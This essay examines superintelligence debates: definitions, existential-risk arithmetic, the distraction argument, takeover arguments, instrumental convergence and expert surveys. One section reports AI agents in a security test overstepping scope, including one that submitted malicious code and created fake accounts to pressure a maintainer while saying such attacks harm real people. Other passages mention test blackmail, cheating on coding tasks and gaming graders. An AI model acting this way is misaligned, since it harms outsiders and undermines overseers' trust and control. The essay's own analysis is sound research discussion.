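# Speculative claims about superintelligence: how they carry values, and whether they crowd out present harms

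## What the dispute is about

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Some computer scientists, philosophers and company executives expect one to be built and want governments to plan for it now, either to secure its benefits or to prevent a catastrophe that could include human extinction.

Critics of the debate about superintelligence say its claims rest on so little evidence that advocates can use them to promote their own social priorities. They also say that policy based on these claims diverts attention, legislation and money from people whom AI is already harming. The dispute became widely known in the spring of 2023, when an open letter and a one-sentence public statement brought the subject into politics.

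### The main terms

The mathematician I. J. Good described an early version of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added a condition, which the science-fiction writer Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

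The usual definition of superintelligence today is close to one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skills. He left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They achieve things that no individual can, but in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. A chess program does not qualify either, because it excels at only one thing. A system that outdid the best physicists, novelists and negotiators at their own work would be a strong candidate.

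Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, but researchers have not agreed on a test for it. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the experts who argued over this largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a score from 0 to 100 per cent on the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people, with a well-educated adult as the benchmark. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, used a looser standard when she suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), she compared the programming skill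 of her company's model Claude with that of Anthropic's top engineers. The same system can therefore be AGI by one definition and fall short by another. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, finds that the definitions reflect incompatible values as well as differing assumptions, so further test results may not settle the dispute.

Frontier AI is a more practical term. It covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, in policy use, those that people expect next. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends the phrase for work on the most advanced current models. The choice of term affects law and diplomacy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that the United Kingdom's 2023 AI Safety Summit centred on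 "frontier AI models", whereas the European Union built part of its AI Act around "general-purpose AI". Rules about frontier AI always have some existing system to apply to, which is not yet true of rules about superintelligence.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes cases in which everybody survives, such as a stable world regime that permanently blocks technological progress. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt what they had lost.

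Much of the case for giving such risks priority rests on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes. A measure with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. Bostrom applied the same arithmetic to the whole human future. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. At roughly a century per life, that makes

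10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. This result depends on Bostrom's openly stated premises that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never be born gets a far smaller number from the same probabilities. Bostrom also granted that most of the risk over the next century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method assigns a precise probability, but he added that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

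Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill proposed the name in 2017. *'Longtermism'* (MacAskill, 2019) distinguishes it from "strong longtermism", the view that long-run outcomes should concern us most. A commenter on the post, Denkenberger, used threats from space to show how the time horizon matters. Denkenberger would pay to detect and deflect asteroids if only people now alive counted, and would add food stores and a defence against comets, at a cost of many trillions of dollars, if hundreds of future generations counted too. MacAskill pointed out that a person can care a great deal about existential risk without being a longtermist, because if extinction is likely this century and people can do something about it, the interests of the present generation are reason enough.

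Present harms are already documented harms from AI, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and pollution. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) summarises a taxonomy that includes unequal treatment of social groups, leaks of private data and the energy used to train large models. A taxonomy lists possible harms, which count as present only when there are actual cases. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of workers who suffer post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of generative systems.

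### How the subject reached politics

For decades, mostly academics and enthusiasts discussed superintelligence. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in March 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, reached a much larger audience. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether people should automate away all jobs, and whether society should risk losing control to "nonhuman minds". They also wanted new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included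 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The letter's footnotes cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in a reply of 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They linked the letter's "hypothetical risks" to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology, and complained that it addressed none of the ongoing harms: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' outputs.

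The critics' claim of "none" goes too far, since the letter's passages on propaganda and watermarking concern synthetic media. They were right that the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data. The link to longtermism is weaker than they suggested. They may have described the institute's outlook correctly, but a signatory could want a pause purely for the sake of people alive today.

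On 30 May 2023 another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, so people could sign it for quite different reasons. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that the world is already grappling with. The signatures of company heads also contributed to the charge that AI companies gain from such warnings.

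Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction" in a speech to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

### The two complaints

One complaint is that speculation lets values pass as forecasts. A speculative claim is a claim about the future whose key steps nobody has observed or can yet test. Critics argue that speakers fill the gaps in the facts with their own preferences about what counts as a good future, whose losses matter, and which gambles are acceptable. Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that the vagueness of AGI and superintelligence allows unfounded claims ranging from alarmist to utopian. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsubstantiated claims.

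Hopeful claims are open to the same complaint. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the argument that humanity should worsen climate change in the short term to develop a superintelligence that would then solve it. That argument combines a forecast about a machine with a judgement about who may have to bear the damage in the meantime.

The other complaint, which philosophers also call the distraction argument, is that speculation crowds out present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes it as the claim that a focus on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from the misinformation, privacy violations and algorithmic bias that current systems cause. Its examples include a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and the position of Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wants the effort to go to known problems. The distraction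 argument is a causal claim, implying that present harms would have received more attention and resources if nobody had warned of catastrophe.

Critics often make both complaints together. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the pause letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefits the institute's supporters, and called ignoring active harms a privilege that some people do not have. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses the year's debate on existential risk as "speculative ideology" and, in the same sentence, demands immediate action on labour displacement, bias and concentrated computing power.

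Either complaint could be true without the other. Suppose a philosopher predicts that superintelligence will let humanity settle other planets, and assumes that this would be good for everyone. No minister acts on the prediction, and the agency that checks hiring software for discrimination keeps its staff and budget. The philosopher has presented a value judgment as part of a forecast, but without taking resources from work on present harms. Now suppose repeated tests show that a frontier model can help a novice attack a power grid. A minister says openly that she considers preventing blackouts more important than preventing unfair hiring, and she moves the agency's ten inspectors to testing models. The forecast is sound and the minister has stated her values, but job applicants have lost their protection.

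The two complaints therefore need different evidence. Checking the first requires identifying which premises in an argument are predictions and which are preferences. Checking the second requires counts of news coverage, laws, staff and grants, and a way to estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

### Why "near-term versus long-term" is a poor label

People on both sides often describe the split as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these words mix up how soon a harm comes, how certain it is and how severe. "How soon" can also refer to either the AI system or its effects. They separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree: capabilities (current systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (immediate or far in the future), certainty and extremity.

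Writers often switch from one dimension to another without saying so. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be. Some problems then fit neither category. For example, algorithms already in use might entrench inequality in ways that later generations cannot undo, which would be a distant effect of a present system. Effects five to ten years away also tend to belong to neither camp.

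The label also hides what people disagree about. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars because he doubted that anyone could work on the problem productively yet. The funder Open Philanthropy gave advanced AI priority because, other things being equal, it cares more about developments that affect more people more deeply. Both could be right, since Ng's argument was about certainty and Open Philanthropy's was about extremity. Moral views matter too, because someone who puts the worst-off first may well choose to work on AI and social justice regardless of when superintelligence might arrive.

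Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the resulting confusion. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and feasible it is to work on the risk today, which a survey about when superhuman AI will arrive could not settle.

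Job loss is also hard to class as either a speculative or a present harm. The signatories of the pause letter list the automation of all jobs among the dangers of a race towards more powerful AI, while *Humanity in the Age of AI* lists labour displacement among the harms already observable. Whether the two sides disagree depends on which systems they mean, how many jobs they think will be lost and by what date, and what evidence they rely on.

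## Which claims about future AI lack evidence

### Five kinds of doubtful claim

The word "speculative" is more useful when limited to claims about advanced AI that depend on steps nobody can yet check. Critics sometimes apply it to any claim about advanced AI they distrust, but claims can be doubtful for other reasons, which call for other tests.

| Kind of claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
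| Uncertain | Do similar past cases give a basis for estimating the odds? | The next model will complete more than half of a company's short research tasks. |
| Extrapolated | Does the claim extend a measured trend past its last point? | The success rate on those tasks will double again within seven months. |
| Conditional | Could the claim be true even if the event after "if" never happened? | If an AI could copy itself freely, switching off one computer would not stop it. |
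| Speculative | Does the claim depend on a step that nobody has observed and nobody can test now? | An AI will redesign itself until it far exceeds the best humans in every field. |
| Unfalsifiable | Is there no observation, at any date, that would count against the claim? | Every AI has hostile aims, and friendly behaviour only shows how well it hides them. |

A claim can be both speculative and falsifiable. The prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 is speculative because nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, but anyone can check it on 1 January 2031. A conditional claim can be sound without giving any reason to expect its condition to be met, which is why the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects when people go from "if" to "we must act now".

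Extrapolations can be wrong even when the past figures are right. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth kept accelerating. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now project a peak of around 11 billion.

### What a review of the academic literature found

Bareis and colleagues examined how well academic papers support their claims about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024, they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for English-language work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or "rogue" and uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and read the abstracts of the remaining 188. They then read 110 of the papers in full and kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these and recorded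 how it defined AI and how it treated dates, probabilities, and the material and political conditions that AI depends on.

Many of the papers tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and tended to assume that machines would acquire them. This is a weak basis for the claim, and an unnecessary one, because a system could cause harm without being conscious. Many papers also gave probabilities. One gave a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years, and another proposed that language-based agents could cut the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make forecasts seem precise when nobody knows how to model the events. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, energy, investment or politics.

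The reviewers conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must put first. This goes further than their evidence, because poor arguments in 81 papers do not make the risk itself implausible. The reviewers mostly describe how common each fault is in words such as "many" and "few", without counts. They acknowledge that their choice of databases missed some views, including critical scholarship published elsewhere, and they deliberately excluded blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place. The search date also matters, because the best evidence about the behaviour of AI agents is from 2026.

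### Harmful actions nobody asked for: observed

For years the standard examples of AI doing something its designers did not want came from very simple systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites a program that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the tomatoes.

The examples are now more serious. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when it discovered that some had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world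 harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. That rate should not be expected in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's general-release models have.

A much wider search found few comparable cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts of Anthropic's models at work, not including the AISI runs. The scan found four incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system, all in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake. Four in 481 million is not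 a useful rate either, because the first pass flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. In the rest, the model probably could not have attacked anything real.

One innocent explanation is that the model thought its targets were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by rerunning the task in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Capable agents therefore sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested, but none of this shows that they want power.

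### Unaided research: measured; faster progress: disputed

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its AI agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks its researchers gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models. The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks suit an agent. The tasks were also short, so the figures do not show how well agents would run a project lasting months.

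They also don't show how much faster research goes. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks, and agents do 46 per cent of them instantly while people do the rest at the old pace. The project still takes 54 per cent as long as before, so the work goes at most 1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. If agents need supervision, the gain is smaller.

Google DeepMind's evidence on the speed of AI progress is mixed. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview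 published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. If the remaining problems are getting harder, AI may be doing a large share of the work needed just to keep progress steady. Recursive self-improvement would then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. Testing this would require estimating how fast the same laboratory would have advanced without AI assistance, which can't be done from a capability index alone.

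### Superintelligence within years: a forecast

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and no existing measure has a threshold that would identify one, so a claim that it will arrive within years is a forecast. Older surveys asked about a lower bar, AI that matches or exceeds human performance. The typical respondent gave even odds of reaching it by dates ranging from about 2050 to 2061. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, warns that such results can go out of date within a few years and notes that the release of ChatGPT changed how respondents saw the pace of progress.

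The intelligence explosion that Good imagined in 1965 is one way AI could move quickly from human level to superintelligence. Philosophers also call this idea the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad defines it as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce the rapid rise in intelligence that the singularity hypothesis predicts. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it would take 20 years. Most versions of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence approaches infinity at a fixed date.

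Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a model of how this might happen:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort spent on improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of improvement requires. The rate of growth is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Suppose a system does its own design work, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, the rate becomes I ÷ (1/I) = I², which is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

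The result depends on the assumption that improvement gets easier, which Bostrom supported with the history of computing, supposing that capacity had been doubling about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace by using far more money and labour. Capacity is also a poor measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

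The philosopher David Chalmers offered another defence. He proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, though only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than him without being able to design such a machine.

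Thorstad adds general reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be improved, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Factories and power stations take time to build, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Exponential increases in computing power have also brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

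Defenders of the hypothesis reply that falling research productivity does not stop progress if the number of researchers grows faster than productivity falls, and that AI could increase that number enormously. Chip capacity, for example, kept doubling for decades while research productivity fell. Thorstad grants that artificial researchers may have better memory and learn faster, but argues that the problems will still get harder. Whether more and better researchers can make up for harder problems is an empirical question, and the dispute over Google DeepMind's progress concerns an early case of it.

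The evidence from games also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Both sides need a measure of general intelligence for their arguments, and neither ratings nor odds provide one.

Thorstad argues only against an intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and steady progress could still carry it past the best humans, which would meet the usual definition of superintelligence. But he points out that slower progress weakens the case for catastrophe, because rival projects would have time to compete and people would have time to react.

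### Taking control from humans: an argument

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". As Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. People can observe a model gaming a test. But the three-year forecast also depends on an argument that systems which learn to game tests could go on to take control from humanity, and nobody has observed that step.

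The researcher Joe Carlsmith has broken the argument into premises, which Thorstad restates. A system is "aligned" if its goals are the ones people want it to have.

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
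4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the six premises 80 per cent gets a combined probability of about 26 per cent (0.8⁶), while someone who gives each 50 per cent gets less than 2 per cent. Modest disagreements about individual premises can therefore lead to very different conclusions. The last premise also includes the value judgement that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, which some philosophers deny.

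Thorstad concentrates on premises 3 and 4. Their defenders usually rely on "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's thesis that a few intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The thesis supports a prediction of catastrophe only if a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

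One argument for that conclusion is that designers can't state human values exactly, so a machine will pursue some flawed substitute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. Thorstad thinks this argument is out of date, because language models understand ordinary moral limits. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect people to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

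The AISI findings weaken that reply. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5, it also answered correctly that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations. A model's statements about what it would do are therefore poor evidence of how it will act. But an attack on one software project is very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known case of a misaligned goal comes close to that.

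Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, count the goals for which an action is best. In a simplified version, an agent can reach three final outcomes, one by letting people switch it off and two by staying on. There are six ways to rank these outcomes, and in four of them the top outcome requires staying on. If 99 outcomes required staying on and one didn't, the top outcome would require staying on in 99 per cent of rankings. In this sense, keeping options open is best for most goals, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that capable agents will therefore tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

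Thorstad replies with an invented case that replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland offers enough outcomes, the same counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are worth about the same, counting outcomes does not predict what agents do.

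He also objects that the theorems treat goals as if they came from shuffling values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, yet upbringing makes a decent person likely to want to help. Training could do the same for a machine. Carlsmith's third premise is a claim about how reliably training does this, so the theorems cannot settle whether the premise is true.

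Carlsmith's argument can also be defended on the grounds that premise 4 requires only some agents to seek catastrophic power, whereas Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range would. If companies deploy millions of agents, a small proportion with dangerous goals might be enough. The argument then depends more on premise 5, because those few would have to overcome both humans and all the other machines.

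### The charge that the case is unfalsifiable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a far more confident claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training methods like today's will produce AI with preferences very different from human ones, and that once such AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everybody as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call this argument closer to theology than to science. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world.

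Barnett and colleagues mainly object to what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory counts as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's motives, since developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same could be said of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

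Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some real behaviour, including blackmail by a model in a test, regular cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that all of this looks human rather than alien. A commenter on their essay thought this missed the point, because a superintelligent person with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

The two sides also disagree about how AI learns. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted from the process, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They therefore expect behaviour to match training much more closely. They also reject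 the claim that people will have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. They argue that AI will probably pass through stages at which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that engineers can correct mistakes along the way, as they did between the early GPT models and GPT-5.

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is only partly right, because some of it can be tested on existing systems. If training produces motives that designers didn't intend, increasingly capable agents should sometimes act on them, so a long record of agents that never did would count against the theory. The AISI incident fits the theory, but it also fits milder ones. But no test on a weaker system can establish that the mismatch between intended and actual motives will be fatal in a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak systems to be mostly harmless, and so do their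 critics, so the good behavior of today's chatbots doesn't favor either side. The critics' confidence that step-by-step correction will keep working also concerns machines that don't exist yet.

Another reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that logical arguments also count as evidence, especially if some failures will appear only in very capable systems. That is a fair reply to anyone who accepts only experiments as evidence. But it doesn't justify the confidence of the book's title, because even a valid argument is only as well supported as its premises. One of the book's premises is that there will be a sharp break between AI that people can correct and AI that they can't, and nobody can test that yet.

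### What expert surveys can and cannot show

Because there is so little direct evidence about loss of control, both sides appeal to expert opinion. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people in the AI field, and 111 answered. Most were academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others expected uncontrollable agents that develop their own drives, such as self-preservation.

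About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it. A headline figure for "concerned experts" can therefore include many who reject the more extreme warnings.

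Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about concepts from AI safety research. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 37 per cent who knew at least a little. Field argues that the concepts should therefore be explained better, but it could be that people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and the response rate was 10 per cent, so the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how common each one is.

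Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a more elaborate method called a Delphi study. Between September and November 2025 they questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds. After each round the participants saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. The list covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

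The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8 per cent for false information. With practical, affordable countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Two of them, environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, have little to do with machines escaping control.

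A loss of $100 billion is enough for a disaster to count in these numbers, so they are not estimates of human extinction. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion because some AI-related damage already exceeded that each year. For comparison, they cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. The 24 figures can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

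Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants specialised in AI risk and had no proven record as forecasters, and that some had nominated themselves. Participants rated only the risks in their own areas, where they may be unusually worried, and each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. Earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

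After the rounds of discussion, the experts still disagreed mainly about how likely catastrophe was. Misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities were among the risks on which they differed most. Experts have no record of past losses to start from for these risks, as they do for familiar problems such as cybercrime.

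## Treating an imagined future as a present demand

Experts who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still have to decide what to do about it now. In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, warned that people making such decisions often begin with a merely possible technology and end by demanding action as if it were on its way. His examples came mostly from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Critics of AI forecasts have since taken up his argument.

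### The nanoethics debate

In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the science of nanotechnology was advancing much faster than the ethics, and that there might be a moratorium on nanomaterials unless the gap closed. Many ethicists responded. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Much of this work concerned devices that nobody had built. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* contrasts the new field with bioethics, which began in earnest in the 1960s, when the medicine it studied had long existed.

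Nordmann did not object to discussing enhancements such as glasses, Viagra and cosmetic surgery, whose effects on ordinary bodies people can study today. He objected to treating unlimited lifespans or direct links between minds and machines in the same way, because they would need breakthroughs that seemed theoretically possible at best. When earlier enthusiasts offered to freeze bodies for later revival, the public mostly wished the customers luck, but he thought the word "nano" had since made this kind of idea respectable.

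### How "if" turns into "must"

Nordmann's clearest example is about ending ageing. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder.
2. Research might make it possible to conquer ageing.
3. Therefore anyone who doubts that the research will succeed within a relevant time is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the first step as a true and legitimate conditional. But the third step requires a treatment that exists, or at least a good reason to expect one, and the second step establishes only a possibility. The supposed wrong also changes from withholding a working treatment to doubting a research programme. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". The "if" drops out, leaving a duty to support the research however unlikely it is to succeed.

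In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache noted that he attributes the murder charge to nobody in particular. He does quote Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. But de Grey was comparing two ways to save a life, not accusing doubters of anything. Nordmann's example therefore shows that the reasoning can lead to a murder charge, but not how often people make one.

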